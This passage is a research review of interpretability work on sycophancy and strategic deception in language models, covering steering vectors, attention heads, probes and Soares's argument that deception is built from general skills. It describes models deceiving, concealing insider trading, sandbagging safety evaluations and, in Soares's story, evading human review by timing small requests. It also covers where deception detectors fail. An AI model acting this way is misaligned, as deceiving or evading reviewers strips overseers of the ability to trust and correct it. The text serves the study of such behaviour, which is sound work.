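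An equally small weight change can be enough to add a fact. ROME inserts a fact with a rank-one edit. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared facts and a disposition in the same model, Gemma 3 12B, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. For the disposition, they trained the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options. For the facts, they gave a city a codename such as "City 12345" and trained the model on its distance and direction from other cities. The model then had to identify the real city and answer further questions about it.

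Wang, Engels and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 in a single layer, but each adapter learned to add nearly the same vector for every text, with only the sign and strength varying. They also trained such vectors directly, and these worked at least as well as the adapters. A single vector was therefore enough for the disposition and for the facts. The vector for safe choices was related to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which suggests that it used a concept the model already had.

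The main difference was where the researchers added the vector. For a city, they added it only at the codename, so the codename acted as a key, as a subject's name does in ROME. For risk, they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the question was about, so the update didn't have to detect when it should apply.

Even when a disposition is conditional, the weight update may not need to detect the condition. In another experiment, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. A vector that they added whether or not the trigger was present produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same task. The vector stopped working when they restored the original attention queries, which determine where the last token draws information from. The vector had apparently changed how the model responded to information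 already present at the trigger, so the existing network distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it.

### When the underlying skill is missing

If a model lacked the abilities that a behavior requires, a small update that produced the behavior would be much better evidence that the behavior's implementation is small. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, may have come close to testing this without intending to. He used low-rank adapters and answers written by larger models to try to give models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters dispositions such as checking their own work and admitting uncertainty.

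When the smallest model had room for long replies, the training lowered its score on a coding test from 36% to 28%. An earlier run that cut off long replies had seemed to show a 15.3-point gain. The trained model often used phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that an answer was wrong, it corrected itself in 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% before training. Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater". Another model, trained on correct answers about French cooking, included fewer of the required facts in its own answers than before.

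He had no more success with methods that left these models' weights unchanged. Reducing the output of selected attention heads never clearly improved a disposition without side effects, and the one apparent success disappeared when he repeated the experiment. A probe meant to detect whether answers were correct scored 0.68 in cross-validation but only 0.52 on new prompts (chance is 0.5).

The models may have been too weak to find their own mistakes, so they had no such ability for an update to switch on. The training data may also explain the result, since the example answers all had a similar style, and in one of the coding experiments 89% of them were essays instead of code. Sadasivan did not test larger models, so his results cannot separate these explanations.

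A better experiment would train two groups of models on the same data, one that can already find its mistakes when asked and one that cannot. If a small update made only the capable models check their work, it would probably be turning on an ability they already had. If it also worked in the other models, it would have to supply much of the missing ability.

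## Sycophancy as one name for several mechanisms

Researchers usually name a steering direction after the behavior it changes. But a direction that changes sycophancy may represent only one kind of sycophancy, or something broader, such as agreement in general. This is easier to test for sycophancy than for most dispositions, because on questions with known answers researchers can compare the model's agreement with users who are wrong to its agreement with users who are right.

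Behavioral evidence alone suggests that "sycophancy" covers more than one disposition. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it protected the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise in a request for advice. Supervised fine-tuning raised some of these measures and lowered others.

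| Sycophancy before and after fine-tuning | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 65.9% → 53.4% | 78.4% → 60.5% | 59.0% → 50.9% |
| Siding with opinions | 71.4% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 84.8% |
| Protecting self-image | 41.2% → 76.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

If a single internal variable controlled all three behaviors, they should have changed together. But some of the fall in the first row may be unrelated to sycophancy, since a model with no chat training may change its answers simply because they are unstable.

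### Directions for agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked for such differences inside models. It distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5), from genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one (18 − 12 = 6), and both from sycophantic praise. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. For each behavior, they averaged the activations at the end of the response and subtracted the average over all the other examples.

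In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat in later layers. The early layers apparently represented only that the reply agreed with the user, while the middle layers also distinguished true claims from false ones. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both throughout, which is less surprising because praise uses different words, which the researchers added to the responses.

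Steering seemed to confirm the separation. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of its two side effects averaged 1.0 point.

However, this is weak evidence that the direction is specific. The model knew all the answers, so before steering it agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. A direction that simply encouraged agreement would also have raised agreement with false claims but not genuine agreement, which was already near its maximum. The test that subtracted the direction for genuine agreement had the same problem in reverse, since agreement with false claims had no room to fall.

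A harder test, on questions about common misconceptions, left room for steering to change the results. Before steering, the model agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its replies and with a true one in 6.2%. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered these figures to 45.3% and 6.0%, while adding the direction for genuine agreement raised them to 50.7% and 9.1%. The first mainly affected agreement with false claims and the second agreement with true ones, but both effects were small.

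### Testing both sides of a question

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tests specificity by having users take both sides of each topic. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs may simply prefer cats, but if it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to the user. The study asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to respond like a friend in casual conversation and to begin each reply with "yes" or "no". On seven of 25 topics, mostly matters of taste, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time.

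The steering vector was the mean activation before disagreement minus the mean activation before agreement, at layer 8. On the seven sycophantic topics, adding it cut agreement by 89%, from an average of 93%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from an average of 96%. Agreement started at about the same level in both groups, so the difference can't be due to one having more room to fall. The gap between the groups was 75 percentage points with the steering vector and only 7 with a random vector. The steering vector therefore suppressed sycophantic agreement more than agreement with true statements, but it was not specific to sycophancy.

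The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement before it replied. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, those for sycophantic and factual agreement had a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Subject matter could explain some of this distance, because one group was largely about pets and drinks and the other about the Earth and vaccines. The steering vector overlapped almost equally with both subspaces, so the overlap cannot explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further than factual agreement. The paper suggests that the model may produce factual agreement through more localized computations that are more resistant to steering.

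The paper calls this distinction readable but not "writable", where writable means that an intervention can change one kind of agreement without changing the other. A probe might distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement very accurately, but adding the probe's vector to the model's activations would still reduce both.

The side effect also depended on the prompt. With a neutral prompt instead of the casual one, the model agreed with the statements on sycophantic topics only 5% of the time without steering. Weaker steering with the same vector reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual prompt.

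### How the contrast shapes the direction

The two studies appear to disagree about whether an engineer can steer sycophantic and genuine agreement separately, but they subtracted different things. Suppose activations have two relevant coordinates, one for agreeing with the user and one for whether that agreement is sycophantic. Let sycophantic agreement average (1, 0.5), genuine agreement (1, −0.5) and disagreement (0, 0), and suppose there are twice as many disagreements as examples of either kind of agreement. Then:

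all agreement − disagreement = (1, 0)

sycophantic agreement − everything else = (1, 0.5) − (1/3, −1/6) = (2/3, 2/3)

genuine agreement − everything else = (1, −0.5) − (1/3, 1/6) = (2/3, −2/3)

The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are at right angles, as they nearly were in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B. The direction for all agreement overlaps equally with both, as in the dual-stance study, so steering along it changes sycophantic and genuine agreement by the same amount. If the second coordinate were always zero, all three directions would be the same, which would explain the similarity of 0.99 in Qwen's early layers.

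The studies also read activations at different times. The dual-stance vector came from just before the reply, whereas *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used the end of the response, when the model had already stated something true or false. Its direction for sycophantic agreement may therefore partly represent the falsehood of that statement rather than a tendency to defer. The layer probably matters less, since the dual-stance vector was also nonspecific at layer 16. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* also extracted a direction for agreement of either kind but reports steering only with the separate directions, so this reconciliation is still largely untested. If it is right, a better contrast could make at least some of the distinction writable.

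A vector can also reduce sycophancy without resembling the vector built for that purpose. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate achieved on average 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Their cosine similarity with the targeted vector was always below 0.17 in absolute value. In Qwen, though, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

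Directions that induce a kind of sycophancy are also not necessarily ones the model needs. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote system prompts meant to make a Gemma 2 model agree out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onward. The probes could have been detecting differences between the system prompts, but they still reached 96.7% when the prompts differed only in the situation they described.

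For each motive, Jain and colleagues then added the eight main directions to runs with a neutral prompt. This reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for fear of conflict. Deleting the directions from runs that already had the motive had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the layer's whole activation. The directions were readable and, for approval-seeking and warmth, largely sufficient to produce the change in behavior, but they were not necessary for it.

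### Agreement on facts and on opinions

Whether two kinds of sycophancy share a direction may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a false claim with endorsing an opinion after first staying neutral on it. They borrowed double dissociation from cognitive science, where two processes count as distinct if damage can impair either one while sparing the other. For each kind of sycophancy, they trained a probe and computed a steering vector, then tested both on the other kind, where a probe at chance would score 0.5.

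| Baez and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts along nearly the same direction, and the steering vector for each worked about as well on the other. In Llama, the vector for opinions could change how often the model endorsed opinions by 59 percentage points, but the vector for facts could change it by only 19. Finding a direction in one model may therefore not show how many directions another model has.

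Baez and colleagues also steered Llama with both vectors, choosing the strength of each separately. The lowest rates they reached were 9% for facts and 7% for opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single vector built from both kinds of examples. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one, but the rate for opinions was half the single-vector rate.

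### Heads that register an error

A model that agrees with a false claim might have failed to detect the error, or it might have detected the error and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper compares prompts in which a user proposes a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" with prompts in which the user proposes the right one. It also compares false statements with true ones when no user has expressed a belief, a contrast it calls factual lying.

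For each contrast, he ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed. He kept as many top heads as the square root of the total, so that the two lists would share about one head by chance. The two contrasts shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of the top 15.

When Pandey silenced those 13 heads, Gemma's sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The model deferred more without the heads, so they can't be where it produces its deference. They seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally helps keep the model from deferring. They don't contain all of its ability to detect errors, because it could still judge isolated statements without them.

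The effect varied across models. In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong user in the test, silencing the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 points. The model's accuracy at judging statements stayed at 50%, but that is chance on true-or-false questions, so it is not evidence that the intervention preserved any knowledge.

Pandey also tested agreement on matters without a correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all three contrasts changed agreement on opinions only slightly, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model. Finding two behaviors in the same heads therefore doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

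At 70 billion parameters, even the effect on factual sycophancy largely disappeared. When Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 attention heads with their averages, sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. Deleting the corresponding direction from the residual stream still raised it by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy among the heads of a large model. If so, the signal might occupy few dimensions but be spread across many heads.

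### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, object that Pandey's heads probably reflect truth rather than the user's opinion, because the user expresses a belief in both of Pandey's prompts and only its correctness differs. They instead compared multiple-choice science questions alone with the same questions followed by a wrong opinion, using only questions where the opinion made the model switch to the wrong answer.

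They copied activations at the last token of the prompt from the run without an opinion into the run with one. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, although the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. As a check, they also swapped the labels of two answer choices without stating any opinion. Copying activations between those runs had no effect before layer 17, so whatever the model added before that layer in the first experiment must have concerned the opinion.

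A few heads in the earlier layers carried most of this signal. Copying the outputs of four of them from the run without an opinion reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Silencing a single head raised accuracy on prompts with a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

These heads did more than copy words from the prompt, since 8 of the top 10 were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it or its letter. But only 4 of the top 10 were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. Different forms of pressure therefore seem to produce the same capitulation through different mechanisms.

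Models also differ in which form of pressure works best on them. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen2.5-1.5B abandoned 49.7% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 37.7% after an emotional appeal, while Llama-3.2-1B abandoned 37.8% after the question and 52.4% after the appeal. They pooled these with two other kinds of pressure when they searched for a capitulation direction. If each kind works through its own mechanism, pooling them may partly explain why they found no usable direction.

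The opinion heads may not be specific to sycophancy either. Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so they did not show whether silencing the heads would also make the model ignore a user who was right. If the heads carry any opinion the user states, silencing them probably would, and the intervention would then have much the same fault as the dual-stance vector.

### What retraining changed

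Detecting an error and deferring to the user seem to be separable. Silencing the attention heads that detect errors made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic, while silencing those that carry the user's opinion made Llama-3.1-8B less so. These are different models, so silencing each set of heads in the same model would give stronger evidence.

A change in training can also affect the behavior much more than it affects the error signal. Meta made Llama-3.3-70B from Llama-3.1-70B by updating only the post-training, and Pandey found that sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. The number of top heads shared between sycophancy and factual lying fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. He also trained two smaller models to prefer answers that corrected a wrong user. In one of them, Mistral-7B, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy prompts still detected false statements almost as well as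 before (0.836, down from 0.844).

Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it, but the signal that persisted marks the user as wrong, and an honest model also needs that signal. Deleting its direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 10.5 points in its predecessor, so the newer model may have become less sycophantic by relying more on the signal. Pandey did not test whether the heads that carry the user's opinion had changed.

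Chen and colleagues did compare those heads before and after chat training, an earlier stage. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were already among the top ten in the base model, but the average effect of the top ten more than doubled with chat training. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Chat training seems to have amplified a signal the model already had, much as a small weight update can select an existing ability.

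The parts of sycophancy that look compact are therefore signals, such as those for what the user believes and whether that belief is false. Sycophancy also depends on how much weight a model gives each signal when they conflict, and none of these experiments traced that weighing to a compact part of the network. Deleting the signal for the user's belief might stop the model from deferring, but it would probably also stop the model from learning from a user who was right.

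## The argument that deception is composed of general skills

Sycophancy appears to depend on signals that a model also uses for other purposes, and strategic deception may have no part of the network to itself at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. To do this, a model has to predict what will happen and understand what other people believe, and it needs the same abilities to plan a project or explain an idea. If deception consists only of such abilities, an engineer cannot delete it without deleting them too.

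### Soares's argument

Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, makes this argument about future AI systems whose developers hope to prevent deception by penalizing it in training. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether deceiving people would help a system reach its goals is a fact about the world and not a property of the system.
2. A system that is good at solving problems in general is good at finding and exploiting useful facts, including this one.
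3. The steps it combines to do so are each innocent and useful for honest work.
4. The system therefore has no deceptive part to remove, and removing the steps would cripple it.

Much simpler software can behave similarly. Suppose a delivery company's program schedules trucks to minimize delays. Trucks that reach an inspection post at lunchtime get through faster because the inspector is away, so the program schedules more trucks to arrive then. The program now helps trucks evade inspection, but it has no separate component for evasion that an engineer could remove.

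Soares illustrates the argument with a story about an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Training has given the system an internal mechanism that detects deceptive thoughts and shuts them down. The system notices that long instructions lead to long delays, which happen because human operators stop to review them. The mechanism blocks any thought about avoiding review, so the system treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. When its attempts to understand the obstacle keep failing, it translates the situation into an abstract graph, a technique that has worked on other problems. Some nodes stand for operators, and the weights on the edges stand for how carefully each operator checks. A search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.

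The mechanism never fires because it has never had to work on graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real systems to think this way. He claims that any set of tools flexible enough for hard problems can combine in ways that developers did not foresee.

He allows that developers could solve the problem by building a system whose goals really would not benefit from deception, or one that never combines its skills to gain the advantages of deception. He thinks the second option would require a much deeper understanding of the system than penalties in training provide. Early success would also be weak evidence of a solution, because a less capable system may deceive only in simple ways that training can suppress.

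### Objections to the premises

Some readers of the essay objected that a system could have honesty among its goals, so deceiving people would not serve its goals overall. Such a system would use its intelligence to look for hidden deception in its own plans, much as a scrupulous business would reject a scheme to break the rules through a contractor. This is close to Soares's first solution. Other readers replied that nobody knows how to train such a goal reliably, partly because penalizing deception also penalizes getting caught.

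The premise about exploiting useful facts describes a system that takes any advantage it can find, and not all current language models do this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived in most of the domains it tested, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B deceived much more broadly. Llama-3.1-8B is by far the least capable of the six, so the tendency to deceive does not simply grow with problem-solving ability. Still, the low rates might rise under stronger incentives, and Soares would expect some restraint before a system becomes capable enough to get around it.

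It is harder to dispute that the individual steps are innocent, but innocent steps can produce a recognizably deceptive result. One reader suggested feeding a system's finished output back into it and checking whether its activations indicate deception. This would not require knowing which steps produced the output, although developers would have to ensure that the system had not learned to evade the check. Complex deception may also be visible in a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated examples known in 2025 still relied on such reasoning, but they do not expect this to remain true of all future models.

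Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the system in the story would resort to a graph when there should be more mundane ways around its inhibitions. Soares said this was a fair question. Xu also thought that most people working on the problem wanted to train systems to report their own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalize deception. Soares replied that shallow training for honest reports would have a similar problem, because the honesty might not keep pace as the system became more capable.

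### A compact gate for a distributed skill

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that the skill of deceiving consists of general abilities, but a disposition to deceive is an inclination to use that skill under certain conditions. A good actor can imitate a liar without being inclined to lie. The skill could be spread across a network while whether the model uses it depends on a compact signal. Refusal seems to work somewhat like this, since features for many topics feed into a direction that controls whether the model refuses. If deception depends on such a signal, an engineer could block it and leave the underlying skills intact.

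Whether a system has a gate for deception, a separate step that an engineer could block, depends on how the system chooses what to do. Suppose it scores every plan it generates and picks the one with the highest score. If the best honest plan scores 6 and the best deceptive plan scores 8, the system deceives. This system has no gate, because it chooses deceptive plans through the same comparison of scores as all other plans. An engineer who blocked that comparison would stop the system from planning at all.

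Now suppose that training adds a penalty for deception:

score = V(p) − c × D(p)

V(p) is how well plan p serves the system's goals, D(p) is 1 if an internal detector recognizes the plan as deceptive and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty. If c is 3, the deceptive plan scores 5 and the honest one scores higher. The network now contains a compact part that affects deception, but this part produces honesty, and deleting it would bring the deception back. It also fails whenever the detector misses a deceptive plan, as happened with the graph in Soares's story, because the plan then scores 8 again.

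Language models may not choose deception by comparing plans. When a model is prompted to lie or to play a dishonest character, the prompt selects the behavior and the model uses its skills to carry it out. A gate is more plausible in that case than in a system that does compare plans.

### What deception could correspond to

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, raise a more basic difficulty. To call a system deceptive is to give an intentional description of it, one that explains its behavior in terms of beliefs and aims. Interpretability research usually produces algorithmic descriptions, which say what operations a network performs. Angelou and Smith consider several ways in which an intentional state could relate to the algorithm:

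- It could have a simple correspondence to one internal variable, as the decision to refuse seems to have to the refusal direction.
- It could consist of several simpler states, each with its own variable.
- It could have redundant or overlapping implementations, for instance a different one for each way of phrasing a question.
- It could emerge from the computation as a whole and correspond to no variable at all.

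They illustrate the last possibility with a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies. The program may know that one move is better than another, but no single fact about the algorithm contains this knowledge. One might object that such a search ends with a score for each move, so the preference is then easy to read from the scores.

Smith and colleagues give a better example, the discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece to open an attack by another. A program may use this tactic so often that opponents plan for it, yet each instance could result from a separate search, with no feature for discovered attacks anywhere in the program. Its scores would rank the moves without identifying their type. Smith and colleagues do not think it very plausible that language models work exactly this way. The example shows only that a regular pattern of behavior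 need not have a common internal cause.

Angelou and Smith's working hypothesis is that strategic deception consists of simpler capabilities, which researchers could study one at a time. All five capabilities they list also have honest uses.

| Component skill | Use in deception | Example of an honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling the world | Predicting what a lie will achieve | Planning an experiment |
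| Modeling itself | Telling whether it is in training or in use | Stating the limits of its knowledge |
| Modeling the user | Judging what the user will believe | Explaining something at the right level |
| Pursuing long-term goals | Keeping up a plan over time | Finishing a large software project |
| Reasoning out of sight | Keeping the plan from an overseer | Answering without writing out every step |

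A commenter on the post objected that researchers could make progress without a general theory of how the two kinds of description relate. He cited Yang and Buzsaki (2024), which he said showed that models evaluate whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. This supports the idea of a gate because it separates the decision from one of the skills involved, but the decision could still involve a large part of the network. The commenter added that even locating a state in one half of a model would be of some use.

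Smith replied that they did not disagree much. He said that some intentional states may have simple correspondences, but that researchers should not assume every state of interest does. He also accepted that a probe trained to detect a particular undesirable behavior might work without anyone solving the correspondence problem.

The same reader then proposed detecting every case where a model says something it believes to be false. Smith doubted this would be enough. A model may store the location of Paris in a simple form, but its belief that a safeguard is adequate could be much harder to find. And someone who says whatever a listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true, can mislead without saying anything they believe to be false.

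### Weights for theory of mind

If deception consists of general skills, damaging one of them should damage honest abilities too. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe. In a typical test, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who has seen only the label thinks is inside.

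Wu and colleagues scored each weight w by

score = average of (∂L/∂w)²

where L is the loss on such tests. They selected the weights with the highest scores, excluded any that were also among the most important for ordinary web text, and replaced those that remained with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. This affected around 0.001% of the weights.

| Accuracy before and after the change | All theory-of-mind tests | False beliefs about contents |
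|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% → 49.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8% → 51.7% | 87.5% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% → 38.1% | 18.5% → 54.5% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% → 63.4% | 74.0% → 73.0% |

Changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect. But changing the selected weights also made most of the models worse at MMLU, and made those that encode word order with rotary position embedding worse at repeating a passage word for word. The selected weights had their largest effects in the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head reads from. Changing them disrupted the encoding of word order and sent attention to the wrong tokens. Jamba does not use rotary position embedding, and the researchers found no set of weights that substantially reduced its theory of mind when changed.

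The weights evidently help a model keep track of text in general. They were necessary for some theory-of-mind tests but not specific to theory of mind, and in two of the models in the table, accuracy on tests of false beliefs about contents rose after the change. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported results for the number of changed weights that most damaged theory of mind, so the effect may look larger than it would in a fresh test.

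These results support the claim that removing the skills behind deception would damage other abilities. They do not rule out a part more specific to deception that the method failed to find. Because they concern a skill, they also cannot show whether a particular part of the network switches the inclination to deceive on or off.

### Reading deception with probes

Probes trained on some kinds of deceptive replies can detect others, which suggests that these replies have something in common inside the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. At a threshold that caused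 false alarms on 1% of unrelated chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

This is strong evidence that deception can be read in that model, at least in cases like these. A monitor would still produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but would also flag about 999 honest ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for a robust defense, and note that the probe sometimes responds to deception as a topic when there is no intent to deceive.

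In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count the directions that carry such information. They had Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of argument. They then deleted the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

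It would be a mistake to conclude that these models have up to 100 mechanisms for deception. Suppose the two kinds of argument differ along a single direction, and each probe is so imprecise that its direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with the true one. Deleting n such directions, all at right angles to one another, leaves

1 − n × 0.2²

of the true direction's squared length. It would take 25 rounds to erase one direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that repeated deletion removed only some of the information about deception, and interprets this as a sign of a partly distributed representation. Imprecise probes could explain some of that result as well.

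Testing probes on new kinds of deception provides better evidence that deception takes several internal forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved detection scores by 0.032, while matching probes to specific types of deception improved them by 0.108 (a score of 0.5 is chance). They chose the matches after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type in advance could do about as well.

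Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for what different cases of deception share. A probe trained on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. When they restricted the probe to the right 8 to 15 of the main directions along which the role-play activations varied, it scored 0.929 and 0.832 on the same tests, still with only role-play as training data. The original probe had apparently relied on features peculiar to role-play, although a small subspace contained a more general signal.

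Finding that subspace required labeled examples from the new situations. When a language model instead chose directions based on descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Yoo and Skapars did not delete any of the directions to see whether deception stopped, so their result shows that deception can be read from a small subspace but does not show that the model needs that subspace to deceive.

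Lies that a model invents for itself may also have a common trace. In an experiment described in *Rift* (2026), Qwen-7B chose to lie about 24 of 35 facts it knew, and Phi-3 about 11 of 35. Every lie had a higher residual rank, a measure of the activations, than a truthful answer about the same fact, and instructing the models to hide their lies did not make the lies harder to detect. However, the truthful answers came from a different prompt, which asked the model to help a teammate, so the prompts may account for some of the difference. A common trace could also be a by-product of lying rather than a gate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

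### Labeled features in a game of lying

Steering offers a more direct test of whether a feature controls deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which some players have hidden loyalties. They gave each model the transcript of a game in progress. The model was the secret leader of one team, and the other players were demanding to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but this was not really enforced, and the model would probably lose if it admitted the truth.

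All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so this is weak evidence of how often any one of them lies. The game also makes lying the obvious way to win, so it may measure how well models play as much as any inclination to deceive people.

When a Gemma model lied, sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive. Only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, and none of the adjustments prevented the lies. The method did work for simpler content. For example, adjusting a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

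DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong or that strategic deception may come from distributed computations. The labels could easily be misleading, because a feature that activates on stories about betrayal need not activate when a model tells a lie. The failure is therefore evidence that the labeled features are not a gate, but only weak evidence that the model has no gate. The model may also have treated the game as fiction, in which case even a real signal for deceiving someone would not be expected to appear.

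In a second experiment, with 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of features did separate responses that made an illegal trade from refusals. But the most distinctive features included ones for securities regulation and for quantity fields in structured data, which may reflect the subject or format of the response. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it.

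### The shortage of true examples

Researchers need examples of strategic deception to test a detector or a gate, but Smith and colleagues argue that few examples can be labeled with confidence. A stick insect misleads predators by how it looks, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and of the three, only the bluff is comparable to strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is more like the opossum, and its behavior may have no mechanism in common with a bluff.

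Role-play causes further confusion. One benchmark cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent who guarded a facility under the White House and had to hide a possible security breach from the president. The model assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The insider-trading scenario used in several of these studies also gives the model a character to play. Prompts may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they thought its belief about its identity might really have changed.

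An instruction or an assigned role could supply a gate that spontaneous deception lacks, so experiments on instructed lies may make the inclination to deceive look more compact than it is.

A stricter definition of deception helps to separate the cases. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) proposes one based on states that function like beliefs and desires. The deceiver must take something to be false, want another party to believe it, and expect its own behavior to bring that belief about. These states must also cause the behavior.

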